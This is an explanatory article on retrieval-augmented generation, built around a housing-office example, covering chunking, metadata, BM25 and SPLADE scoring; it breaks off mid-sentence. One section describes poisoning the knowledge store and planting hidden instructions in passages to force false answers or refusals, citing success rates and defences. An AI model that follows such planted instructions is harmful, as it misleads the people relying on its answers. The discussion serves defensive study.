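# Retrieval-augmented generation as an inspectable knowledge interface

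## What retrieval-augmented generation is and what it promises

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a search program fetches passages from an external collection of text and a language model writes its answer from them. Without retrieval, a language model answers only from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. With retrieval, the same model can answer from a hospital's treatment guidelines or a company's manuals. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method and gave a general recipe for it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Because the collection is a separate part of the system and consists of ordinary text, people can in principle read what the system draws on, correct it, or replace it, all of which are hard to do with knowledge stored in the weights.

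### Knowledge in the weights

*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) represents an ordinary language model as y = f_θ(x). The model computes the output y from the input text x using only its weights θ. The knowledge stored in those weights is usually called parametric memory.

A language model doesn't store each fact as a separate entry, so no single number in its weights holds the capital of France. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that a model reconstructs a fact each time more than it looks it up. They studied the OLMo 2 models because the training data are public, which let them check which facts were in the data. For rare facts, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations scored 84%, while the model's own answers scored only 54%, though the gap narrows in larger models. Asking a model questions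 is therefore a poor way to find out which facts it holds.

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the name "fact tracing" for the task of attributing a model's assertion to specific training examples. *NanoKnow* (2026) still lists it as an open research question. One obstacle is the size of the training data, which for a single OLMo 2 model comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). Influence functions, the classical technique for estimating how much one training example affected one output, require too much computation at that scale. OLMoTrace instead finds word-for-word matches between an answer and the training data, which takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length. Its developers warn that a match does not show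 that the document caused the answer or that it supports it. The tool also needs the full training data, which many developers do not release.

Correcting a fact is no easier. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed model editing, which changes a small set of weights to change one fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine such methods on two open models. In their running example, the edit makes a model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French". They then added "not" to the end of the query. On one standard dataset, MEMIT, a well-known method, produced the new answer for 98.2% of the plain queries and for 69.4% of the negated ones, where it should hardly ever appear. The edit seems to link the name to the new answer largely regardless of the words between them.

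The paper's claim of a complete collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On one of them, with the Llama model, the negated queries produced the edited word only 4 to 8% of the time. But reversing the test on that dataset, by editing with the negated sentence and asking the plain question, still produced the word in 34 to 56% of cases.

A correction ought to carry over to related facts as well. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 edits in which methods that change the model's weights updated fewer than half of the related facts. Methods that put the new fact into the prompt did better, and RAG takes roughly this approach.

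### The fixed pipeline

Suppose a housing office runs an assistant for tenants, and a tenant asks how much notice they must get before their tenancy ends. The rule used to be 30 days and is now 60. The office's documents contain the new rule, but the model learned the old one in training. The simplest kind of RAG system would handle the question as follows.

1. Before anyone asks anything, a program cuts the office's documents (the knowledge store) into passages, often about a paragraph long. From these it builds an index, a data structure that makes them quick to find.
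2. The tenant's question arrives and becomes the query. A search component, the retriever, compares it with the index and returns the k best-matching passages, where k is a small number that the developers chose in advance, say 5 or 10.
3. The system pastes the passages into the model's prompt together with the question, gives each a number, and adds an instruction to answer from them and to cite them.
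4. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of generator, writes an answer with markers such as [1].
5. The interface turns each marker into a link to the passage with that number.

The pipeline puts every question through a fixed sequence of steps, whereas in a search agent the model determines what to look up and when to stop.

In step 4, the generator writes the marker as part of its text. It produces "[1]" the same way it produces "days", by predicting what comes next. None of the five steps compares the sentence with the passage that the number refers to, though developers can add such a check.

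### The formulation of 2020

The system that Lewis and colleagues built used Wikipedia as its store: a copy from December 2018, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The generator was BART, a model with 400 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. Instead of pasting all the passages into one prompt, they had the generator read the question with one passage at a time, and combined the results:

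p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z), with the sum running over the k retrieved passages z.

Here x is the question, y an answer and z a passage. The first factor, p(z|x), is the weight the retriever gives to a passage given the question. The second, p(y|x,z), is the probability that the generator writes the answer y after reading the question and that one passage. The probability of the answer is approximately the sum of the products of these two factors over the passages. The formula uses ≈ because the sum includes only k of the 21 million passages.

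Some invented numbers for the housing office show what the formula does. Say k is 2. Passage A states the 60-day rule and gets a weight of 0.7. Passage B is about deposits, does not mention notice, and gets 0.3. After reading A, the generator writes "60 days" with probability 0.9 and "30 days" with probability 0.1. After reading B, it can rely only on its training, and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The overall probability of "60 days" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and that of "30 days" is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. The new rule is more likely, but the old one still has almost a third of the probability.

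Parametric memory has no separate term in this sum. It affects the second factor, since the generator is already inclined towards some answers before it reads a passage. This matters for inspection because one can use Bayes' rule to divide the credit for an answer among the passages. For "60 days", passage A gets 0.63/0.69, or 91%, which seems right. For "30 days", passage B gets 0.24/0.31, or 77%, although B contains nothing about notice periods. The formula assigns all the credit to passages, even when the answer came from the generator's weights.

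Lewis and colleagues observed something close to this in a variant of their model that can draw on a different passage for each token:

p(y|x) ≈ Π Σ p(z|x) · p(y_i|x,z,y_1…y_{i−1}), with the product running over the tokens y_i of the answer.

The model now sums over the passages at every token. Lewis and colleagues had it write a quiz clue about Hemingway and plotted the credit each passage received as the text grew. When the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, the credit went to the passage that mentions the book. After the first token of the title, the credit spread over all the passages, as if it no longer mattered which one the model was reading. BART could finish the title from "The Sun" without retrieval, so the rest was evidently stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google, the system also gave the right answer in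 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained it. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers from passages. It does improve accuracy, but it also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

Most current systems don't compute the sum. Asai and colleagues describe how developers moved from training the retriever and generator together to placing retrieved passages in the prompt of an already trained model, with no further training. The model then reads all k passages at once, roughly y = f_θ(x, z₁, …, z_k). The retriever's weights determine which passages are included, and perhaps their order, but are not used after that. This is much simpler, and it works with models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. But there is no longer a separate probability for each passage, so these systems lack even the imperfect accounting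 of the 2020 model. Asai and colleagues also attribute two problems to the loose coupling of retriever and generator: models give answers that the passages do not support, and irrelevant passages easily mislead them.

### Three promises

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that people can read knowledge in explicit records, correct it one item at a time, move it to another model and attach a source to it, and that knowledge in weights lacks these properties or has them only weakly. The hopes for RAG amount to three promises, which are worth separating because a system can fulfil one without fulfilling another.

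**A reader can see which sources the system consulted.** Lewis and colleagues pointed out that their store was human-readable because it consisted of raw text. A RAG system retrieves passages before it writes, so it can show exactly which ones the generator received. OLMoTrace, by contrast, searches for matching documents after the answer is written. According to Asai and colleagues, earlier studies found that attributions are more accurate when the model has the evidence while writing than when a program searches for support afterwards. However, the list of retrieved passages doesn't show whether or how the generator used them.

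**People can change the knowledge without retraining the model.** When the housing office replaces a document, the program updates the index and can retrieve the new rule for the next question. Lewis and colleagues tested this by replacing their whole Wikipedia index with an older one. Asai and colleagues add that an operator can also remove text, such as text that raises privacy or copyright concerns. This is a great improvement over model editing because anyone can open the document and read the correction. But the correction changes only the document store, so the old 30-day rule is still in the model's weights.

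**Developers can replace one component and keep the others, but the change may affect the system's accuracy.** An office that keeps its documents outside the model can switch to a better model and keep using the same documents. Asai and colleagues credit the single-prompt design with letting developers plug in different retrievers and models. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their learned retriever with a word-matching one, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, while accuracy on a fact-checking task rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%.

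In the housing office, one of these promises can hold while another fails. If the assistant displays the passage with the new rule but still answers "30 days", the tenant can see the source but the update has not taken effect. The assistant might instead answer "60 days" while the interface hides the passages, in which case the update has worked but the tenant has no way to check it. Even if both work, switching to a new model that relies more on its training could bring back the old rule, although nobody has changed the documents.

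One version of the assistant shows the tenant "60 days [1]" and another shows "30 days [1]", with both markers linking to the same genuine, current housing office document. A tenant who opens the link will catch the wrong answer, but one who takes the marker as a sign that the answer has a source behind it will trust both equally and may pack up a month too early. Even the right answer doesn't prove that the model used the passage. If the office later moves to a model whose training data include the new rule, that model can produce "60 days" from its weights and add [1], and a tenant who opens the link will still find that the document supports the answer.

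## The knowledge store: how documents become passages and who can change them

The housing office's assistant can retrieve only what its store contains. Suppose the office adds a six-page PDF guide for tenants. The section headed "Ending a tenancy" includes a rule that the landlord must give 60 days' notice. A few lines later, there is a condition: "This period applies only to tenancies that have lasted more than a year." Before the assistant can use the guide, a program has to turn it into passages, and the rule and its condition may end up in different ones.

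### From document to passage

The program first parses the PDF, which means extracting its plain text. A PDF records where characters sit on the page but often doesn't mark which lines are headings or which column a cell belongs to, so parsing can scramble a table or turn a heading into ordinary text. A person can check for these errors by comparing the extracted text with the original page. Some systems have a language model guess the missing structure. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, removed the headings from 200 Wikipedia articles and asked a model to divide each article into sections again. The model produced usable divisions for 198 articles, but 116 of those divisions needed repair.

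Next the program cuts the text into passages. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words or tokens, as Lewis and colleagues did with Wikipedia. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, point out that this can break a sentence in two, and that a sliding window reduces the damage by repeating the end of one passage at the start of the next. Other programs cut at paragraphs or headings. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a "small2big" method, which searches short passages but returns a longer stretch of text around the match. Each method produces a list of passages that anyone with access can read.

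The program then attaches metadata, such as the title, author, date, version and access rights, which people can read as easily as the text. These fields describe the whole guide, so the program has to copy them to every passage. If it fails to copy the access rights, an answer to a tenant can include a passage from a confidential file that the tenant could not have opened.

Finally, the program builds the index. A word index is still readable because it lists the passages that contain each word, such as "notice". But an embedding index consists of long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the program has represented the guide well.

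### What cutting loses

Suppose the cut falls between the two sentences about notice. Passage A ends with the 60-day rule, and passage B begins "This period applies only to tenancies that have lasted more than a year." Passage B contains neither "notice" nor "60 days", so a search for notice periods may well miss it. A tenant of eight months asks how much notice she must get, and the assistant answers "60 days [1]". The link opens passage A, which contains the 60-day rule, so she could check the citation and still not learn that the rule doesn't apply to her.

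The second sentence can also disappear. The test system in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps only passages of more than 20 tokens. If the sentence about one-year tenancies were left over as its own passage at the end of a document, a filter like this would delete it. The study checks whether the correct answer survives the cutting and filtering before any search. This check is easy to run, but the housing guide would pass it because "60 days" would still be there.

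Longer passages would keep the two sentences together more often. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (Bhat, Rudat and colleagues, 2025) measured how passage length affects search on six sets of questions, using two embedding models, Stella and Snowflake. For three of the sets, the table gives the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked passage was the right one.

| Questions | Model | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
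|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short facts from Wikipedia) | Stella | 64 | 57 | 39 |
| | Snowflake | 61 | 54 | 43 |
| TechQA (technical support) | Stella | 5 | 40 | 62 |
| | Snowflake | 4 | 43 | 72 |
| COVID-QA (biomedical papers) | Stella | 52 | 42 | 31 |
| | Snowflake | 39 | 41 | 54 |

Short passages suit questions with short answers. Answers average 4 tokens in SQuAD and 47 in TechQA. A 47-token answer fits entirely within a 64-token passage only if it starts in one of the first 18 positions, so splitting answers across passages probably explains much of the 5% by itself. On COVID-QA, the best length differs between the two models, although that set has only 55 documents. An office therefore can't assume that a passage length from someone else's system will work in its own.

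Long passages can also cause problems when the model generates an answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) found that answers got worse once the generator received more than about 2,500 tokens of retrieved text, which three passages of 1,024 tokens exceed. It also found no measurable benefit from overlapping passages. However, its questions came from Natural Questions, and an average over general questions is weak evidence about the rare case where a passage boundary separates a rule from its exception.

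### Adding context to passages

A program can attach a short explanation to each passage instead of making passages longer. In a version the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, a language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the passage belongs. Anthropic reported a 35 to 49% reduction in the share of searches that missed the right passage. Kuehlkamp and colleagues note that this figure comes from the company's own benchmark and has not been peer reviewed.

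Their own experiment compared the technique with simpler ones, keeping the average passage length the same. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how early it covered the relevant evidence. On questions about scientific papers, fixed-length passages scored 0.098. Adding model-written explanations raised this to 0.114, but cutting the same text at section boundaries, with nothing added, reached 0.117. A model had identified those sections and written their headings without seeing the authors' own. Adding each passage's own model-written heading raised the score to 0.125, while adding headings from other documents lowered it to 0.109. The differences are small, and the study did not test the answers a generator would write, but the pattern was similar on Wikipedia articles. Using the authors' own sections and headings instead made no measurable difference for the papers and helped slightly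 on Wikipedia. A document that already has good headings therefore needs no machine-written text at this step, which makes its passages easier to inspect. This approach seems to suit legal text as well. *StrucChunk* (2026) reports that cutting along the structure of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covered every section with 40.3% fewer passages than a standard splitter.

Adding surrounding context to passages can make search within a single document worse. In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026), adding it to paragraph-length passages made search within one book about 11% worse and barely changed search across a whole collection on average. A likely reason is that the shared context makes passages from the same book look more alike.

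*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) is the closest test for the notice rule. It uses questions about Danish and Polish laws where the right passage makes sense only together with another clause it refers to. Even when a model had added context to every passage, the best system placed the right passage among its first ten results for only 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The questions are deliberately hard, since Jalocha and Michelsen removed those that a search without context could solve. They also found flaws in about a fifth of the questions they checked by hand. Using a smaller model to write the context lowered the figures to 40% and 42%, whereas using a weaker embedding model made almost no difference.

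One failure involves a Danish housing provision under which the municipal board allocates vacant homes for the elderly, except in cases covered by another section. The model's added text described the waiting list and the order of allocation correctly but left out the exception, which was what the question was about. A reader could have noticed the omission by comparing the added text with the law. To allow that comparison, a system has to store the added text separately and label it as machine-written. Otherwise a tenant who opens a citation may mistake the model's text for the original.

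Adding context to passages helps most when a store contains many near-identical documents. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) searched 362 non-disclosure agreements and found that over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong agreement. For example, a question about an agreement with Evelozcity retrieved the title of another company's contract. Attaching a summary of about 150 characters to every passage roughly halved the rate of these mismatches across their four collections. Summaries that followed legal experts' guidance worked no better than generic ones. A housing office has the same problem if it keeps its 2024, 2025 and 2026 guides in one store and they differ mainly in a number.

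### Who writes to the store, and what a date proves

A date field may not reliably separate the three guides, because it can record when someone wrote the text, when someone uploaded the file, or when the rule took effect. If the office moves to a new website in 2026 and uploads everything again, the old guide may carry a 2026 date and still contain the old 30-day figure. The author field has a similar weakness. In a private store, the login record can show which employee's account uploaded a file, which is good evidence of who uploaded it but not that the content is right. On the open web, a page's owner fills in both fields and can change the date without changing the text.

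The larger difference is who can add or change documents. A housing office can restrict its store to a few employees and have a second person approve each change. An assistant that searches the web accepts text from anyone with a website, and its operator has usually checked none of it. Restricting access doesn't remove the risk entirely. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists company insiders among the possible attackers, along with Wikipedia editors and website owners. It also cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

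Many people who write for the web have a commercial reason to influence AI answers. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of making content more visible in those answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors introduced the term in 2023. By 2026, Adobe was selling a product for it, and Google had argued in a published guide that the work is still ordinary search optimisation. Its effectiveness is disputed, and marketers have complained that the tools that track it give inconsistent results. GEO doesn't require false statements. A letting agency's page on notice periods may be entirely accurate and still displace a tenants' union page that explains how to challenge a notice, and checking the agency's page for errors would not reveal this.

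### Planted documents and hidden instructions

People who can edit the knowledge store can also add false text to it. Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. Without access to the retriever or the generator, they got the system to give their chosen false answer to 97% of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) showed that one planted text per question can be enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer.

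Results from later tests were more mixed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks. In its tests on Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 62% of the time. Adding more passages that contained the correct answer reduced this to 11%, and reduced the success rate of the strongest version of the single-text attack from 88% to 50%. Repeating correct information therefore gives a store some protection. A small office store probably lacks this protection because it states each rule only once or twice, and adding copies would mean more places to update when a rule changes.

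Some planted texts contain an instruction to the model instead of a false fact. This can work because the generator receives the retrieved passages and the operator's instructions in the same prompt. In a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one such attack produced the attacker's answer in 93 to 100% of cases on five standard question sets, but in 14% and 5% on expanded versions of two of these sets, which contain more correct passages. Another such attack, which tries to make the system refuse to answer, succeeded in 68 to 100% of cases on the standard sets and in at most 3% on the expanded ones. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) cites another benchmark, SafeRAG, in which even obvious attacks got past filters and advanced models.

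Defences help, but their measured benefit depends on how one counts successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences and found that methods for detecting planted text had little effect on most attacks, while combinations of methods gave partial protection. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) examined a defence called TrustRAG on 100 questions with one planted passage each. The attacker's words appeared in 60 answers both with and without TrustRAG, but some of those answers mentioned the false claim in order to reject it. A language model classified 35 answers as endorsing the claim without the defence and 11 with it. Dahal and Xiong read 40 disputed cases themselves, and their reading supports counting endorsements. Telling the generator to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased endorsements from 35 to 61.

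Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that flags unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five. The system retrieved five passages per question, so five planted ones could fill the prompt, leaving no genuine passages to compare them with. The tests were small and mostly used one fairly small model, but they show why a detection rate means little unless the number of planted passages is also reported.

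### Finding a planted passage afterwards

Readability helps once someone has noticed a wrong answer. If the system kept a record of which passages the generator received, the operator can look them up, delete the false one and update the index. A false fact learned in training can't be removed this way. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a tool that automates the search. It starts from a question that got a wrong answer, identifies the planted texts among the best matches, and repeats the search until none remain, because deleting one planted passage may just move the next one up the ranking. According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), many defences block suspicious text when a question arrives but typically don't tell the operator what to remove from the store, so the text stays there for the next question.

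All of this depends on somebody noticing a false passage. PoisonedRAG's texts are meaningful prose, so a reader can tell that one is false only if they already know the right answer, and a tenant who asks about notice periods usually doesn't. The attack and defence studies measure how well a method works once it is running, but not how often operators look through their stores. At one text a minute, one person would need more than 20 years of eight-hour working days to read the 2.7 million texts in the PoisonedRAG experiment. The same person could read a housing office's 2,000 passages in under a week, and the office could keep up afterwards by having someone read each new or changed document before the program indexes it. An assistant that searches the open web has no similar stage where a person could read everything first.

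## Word-matching search: a score that can be read

Once the tenants' guide is in the store, a retriever selects the few passages to be passed to the generator. Lexical search, the oldest method, compares the words of the query with the words of the passages. It is also the easiest to check, because anyone with a calculator can work out why one passage ranked above another.

### The inverted index

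Lexical search uses an inverted index, which resembles the index at the back of a book. For each word, it lists the passages that contain the word and how often the word occurs in each. To build it, a program splits every passage into words, usually converts them to lower case, and adds the passage to each word's list. The program also stores the length of each passage.

Suppose the store has 1,000 passages, of which 50 contain "notice" and 10 contain "tenant". For the search "tenant notice", the retriever reads the lists for those two words and scores only the passages on them, 60 at most. Skipping the other 940 or more makes lexical search fast, but it also means that a passage with neither word can't appear in the results. The passage that limits the 60-day rule to tenancies of more than a year contains neither word, so this search misses it.

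### How BM25 scores a passage

The most common scoring formula is BM25, short for "best matching 25", which Stephen Robertson and others at City University in London developed in the 1990s for a search system called Okapi. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, write it as follows:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · K), with the sum running over the words t of the query

K = 1 − b + b · (length of the passage / average length)

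IDF(t) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage, N is the number of passages in the store, and n is the number that contain t. The developers choose the settings k₁ and b.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. "Tenant" occurs in 10 of the 1,000 passages, so its weight is log(990.5/10.5) = 4.547. "Notice" occurs in 50, and its weight is log(950.5/50.5) = 2.935.

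The fraction after the IDF controls how much repetition counts. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, where K is 1, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.375 for two and 1.96 for ten. It never reaches 2.2, however often the word occurs. The reasoning is that a few mentions of tenants already suggest that the passage is about tenants, and further mentions add little evidence. Filling a page with the same keyword therefore does little to raise its score.

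K corrects for passage length. Repeated words should count for less in a long passage if it is just wordy, but not if it covers more material. The setting b is a compromise between these two possibilities, ranging from 0, which ignores length, to 1, which corrects for it fully.

A passage of average length that contains "tenant" twice and "notice" once scores 9.19, with "tenant" contributing 4.547 × 1.375 = 6.25 and "notice" contributing 2.935 × 1 = 2.94. Another passage of the same length contains the rule "The landlord must give a renter 60 days' notice" but scores only 2.94 because it never uses the word "tenant". A passage about repairs that mentions a tenant once scores 4.55, so it ranks higher despite having nothing on notice periods. If all ten "tenant" passages are of roughly average length, they all rank above the "renter" passage, and a system that retrieves five passages will not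 pass it to the generator.

The sum also shows that the "renter" passage ranked lower because "tenant" added nothing to its score. The operator can calculate the effect of changing "renter" to "tenant" before making the edit. It would raise the passage's score from 2.94 to about 7.39. It would also lower the top passage's score from 9.19 to 9.06, even though nobody had edited that passage, because "tenant" would then occur in 11 passages and be slightly less rare. Reproducing a score later therefore requires the state of the whole store at the time, as well as the passage itself.

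### What the sum leaves out

A passage about a tenant who didn't notice a leak can have the same word counts as the one about notice periods, and it would then also score 9.19. The outdated guide with the 30-day rule would get the same score too if it differs from the new guide only in the number. The BM25 score doesn't show which text is relevant or true.

Equal scores are a further problem because they can make rankings change from run to run. *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability* (2018) found this in search engines that build the index with several processes in parallel. An office that rebuilds its index could therefore find the old rule ranked above the new one, even though no document or setting has changed.

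The score of 9.19 is not a probability either. BM25 comes from a model of the odds that a passage is relevant, but the derivation treats the query words as independent pieces of evidence and drops every quantity that is the same for all passages, since those can't affect the order. The resulting score is good for ranking passages, but the operator can't tell from it whether the best passage is good enough to answer from.

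To check the sum, a reader also has to know how the text was processed before the program counted the words. Many systems use stemming, which reduces related forms to a common stem, so that "tenants" counts as "tenant" and "noticed" counts as "notice". Without stemming, a passage that contains only "tenants" scores nothing for "tenant". The score also depends on whether the searched text includes document titles. Velev (2026) notes in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* that adding titles substantially improves results on one standard collection and can make them worse on another.

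The settings can reverse a ranking. An average-length passage that contains "tenant" and "notice" once each scores 7.48 whatever the settings. A passage twice as long that contains "tenant" twice and "notice" once scores 6.96 with k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75, which are common textbook values, and ranks second. With 0.9 and 0.4, the defaults in the software that Velev used, it scores 7.77 and ranks first. *Okapi BM25*, a section of a 2008 textbook, advises choosing the values by testing them on sample questions. It also points out that the IDF formula gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half of the documents. If 600 of the 1,000 passages contain "landlord" and the query includes that word, a passage that contains it once loses about 0.4 points. Some versions of the formula prevent this by setting a minimum of zero or by adding 1 inside the logarithm.

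The name "BM25" therefore doesn't fully specify a calculation. *Toward Reproducible Baselines* (2016) cites an experiment in which four systems, all described as implementing BM25, differed widely in search quality. Differences in the formula may not be the main cause. BCS IRSG's *BM25*, a note from the British Computer Society's search specialists, discusses a study in which Chris Kamphuis and co-authors compared eight variants of the formula on three collections of news articles and found no significant differences. Most search vendors claim to use BM25 but never go into details, according to the note, so their customers can't recompute the scores.

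The user also has to know the office's vocabulary to find its rule. A tenant who types "how long before they can kick me out" has used neither "tenant" nor "notice", so the retriever will return whatever passages contain "kick" or "long". *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) tests BM25 on harder questions, for which the relevant document may supply a missing concept or rule without resembling the question or its answer. The sum shows why BM25 missed a passage, but only to someone who already knows that the passage exists and asks about it, and the tenant sees only the results.

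### SPLADE: readable words, unexplained weights

One way to find the "renter" passage is to add words to the query. In a technique called query2doc, a language model writes an imaginary answer to the question, and the retriever adds the answer's words to the query before running BM25. If the imaginary answer mentions renters, the search will find the passage, and the interface can show the user which words the retriever added.

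In learned sparse retrieval, a neural network chooses both the words and their weights. The best-known system of this kind is SPLADE. It builds on BERT, a small language model that learned to guess hidden words in sentences. At each position in a text, BERT gives a score to every entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. SPLADE converts these scores into one weight per entry:

w_j = max log(1 + ReLU(s_ij)), with the maximum taken over the positions i in the text

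Here s_ij is BERT's score for vocabulary entry j at position i. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, the logarithm dampens large ones, and the maximum keeps each entry's highest value across the text. Training also penalises the model for using many entries, so most weights are zero. This is what "sparse" means, and it lets the system store the remaining weights in an inverted index. A passage's score is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of each entry's weight in the query times its weight in the passage.

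With invented weights, the query "tenant notice" and the "renter" passage might give this result:

| Vocabulary entry | Weight in query | Weight in passage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenant | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| notice | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| renter | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| , (comma) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 8.1 |

The passage doesn't contain "tenant" and the query doesn't contain "renter", yet these two entries supply 5.0 of the 8.1 points. A reader can check this addition as easily as a BM25 score. But the BM25 weight of 4.547 follows from a count the reader can repeat, whereas the 1.4 comes from a network with millions of parameters, and no further calculation explains it. The effect of an edit is also harder to predict, because BERT processes the text as a whole. Changing one word can change the weights of many others, and the operator has to run the model again to find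 out.

The table includes a comma because SPLADE does give weight to punctuation. In *Understanding Wacky Weights*, Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026) cite the query "androgen receptor define", to which one version of SPLADE added "is" with a weight of 70, a comma with 68 and "the" with 56. In their own experiments, the added words also included unrelated first names such as "edmund" and "janet". They suggest that SPLADE uses some of these additions to represent other meanings. "Pedro", for example, seemed to stand for topics related to Latin America.

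To test whether such entries help search, they ranked all added words by how little they mattered in the retrieved documents. They then deleted the most unrelated ones from the queries and compared the harm to search with that from deleting added words at random. For SPLADE-v3, on the collection it was trained on, deleting many unrelated words hurt search clearly more than random deletion did. On about nine of ten other collections, the difference was absent or slightly in the opposite direction. The exception was a set of questions from Quora.

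 Polyakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses these words to fit its training collection too closely.

Their measure also counts a sensible synonym as unrelated if the retrieved documents don't use it, but this is unlikely to explain a comma with a weight of 68. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* describes learned sparse models as keeping the interpretability of word-based search, which Polyakov and colleagues dispute. They also found that a stricter penalty on the number of entries per text made unrelated words somewhat less common, with almost no loss of search quality. Developers can therefore make the weights a little easier to read, but they still can't see the reason for each one.

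### BM25 against neural retrievers

Velev compared 33 retrievers on seven collections, using each retriever as its developers supply it. The table shows results for two of the collections. MS MARCO consists of web searches. Each search scores 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten contain none, and the final score is the average over all searches. BEIR combines 14 public datasets from different fields. Its score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the top ten results with the best possible ordering.

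| Retriever | Type | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word matching | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| BM25 with query2doc | word matching, added words | 0.204 | 0.462 |
| SPLADE-v3 | learned sparse | 0.403 | 0.508 |
| DPR | embeddings, 2020 | 0.106 | 0.251 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | embeddings, large model | 0.389 | 0.612 |

BM25 is well behind the best neural retrievers on both MS MARCO and BEIR. Part of the gap on MS MARCO exists because many neural retrievers, including SPLADE, were trained on examples from that collection. BEIR is the fairer guide for an office whose documents no retriever has seen. On BEIR, BM25 easily beats DPR, the design behind the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, even though their retriever did much better than word matching on Natural Questions. A neural retriever's advantage on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

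Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Clavié and colleagues adjusted BM25's settings for each of 15 BEIR datasets, and it still averaged 0.419 against 0.502 for SPLADE-v3. On FEVER, where the task is to find evidence about factual claims, BM25 scored 0.481 and SPLADE-v3 0.796. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the scores were close, at 0.686 for BM25 and 0.710 for SPLADE-v3. On Touché, where the task is to find arguments on disputed questions, BM25 scored 0.667 and SPLADE-v3 0.293. An office would learn more from trying both on fifty of its own tenants' questions than from these averages.

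Learned sparse retrieval remains competitive with embeddings. *SPARSEUP* (2026) reports an average score of 56.4 out of 100 on 13 BEIR datasets for a sparse model, which trails an embedding model trained on the same data. A second version, trained on some additional data, reached 59.2 and beat that embedding model on 10 of 13 benchmarks, with a wide margin on LIMIT, a test that exposes a weakness of embeddings. A retriever that uses readable words therefore no longer has to perform much worse, though the words still carry SPLADE's unexplained weights.

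BM25 was the fastest retriever in Velev's tests, averaging 28 milliseconds per query, compared with 154 for embedding models built on large language models. A tenant wouldn't notice the difference, but BM25 is also cheap to operate because it doesn't need a neural network. Velev also looked at the tenth of the queries on which each retriever did worst. Retrievers of different types often failed on different queries, so he recommends combining them, after measuring how much their failures overlap. The operator of a combined system can still print the BM25 part of the score to see whether a passage was retrieved because its words matched the query.

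## Vector search: ranking by learned similarity

If a tenant types "how long before they can kick me out", BM25 can't find the "renter" passage, which states the 60-day rule. Dense retrieval, or vector search, may succeed because it compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred to a few thousand, that a neural network computes from a text. Training adjusts the network so that a question's embedding is close to the embeddings of passages that answer it.

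### Two encoders and a dot product

The usual design has one network for queries and another for passages, although some systems use the same network for both. Each network computes a vector for every token in a text and then reduces these to a single vector, for example by averaging them. As Shah and colleagues explain, keeping the two networks separate allows the system to embed the whole store in advance. When a question arrives, only the query encoder has to run. The score of a passage is the dot product of the two embeddings:

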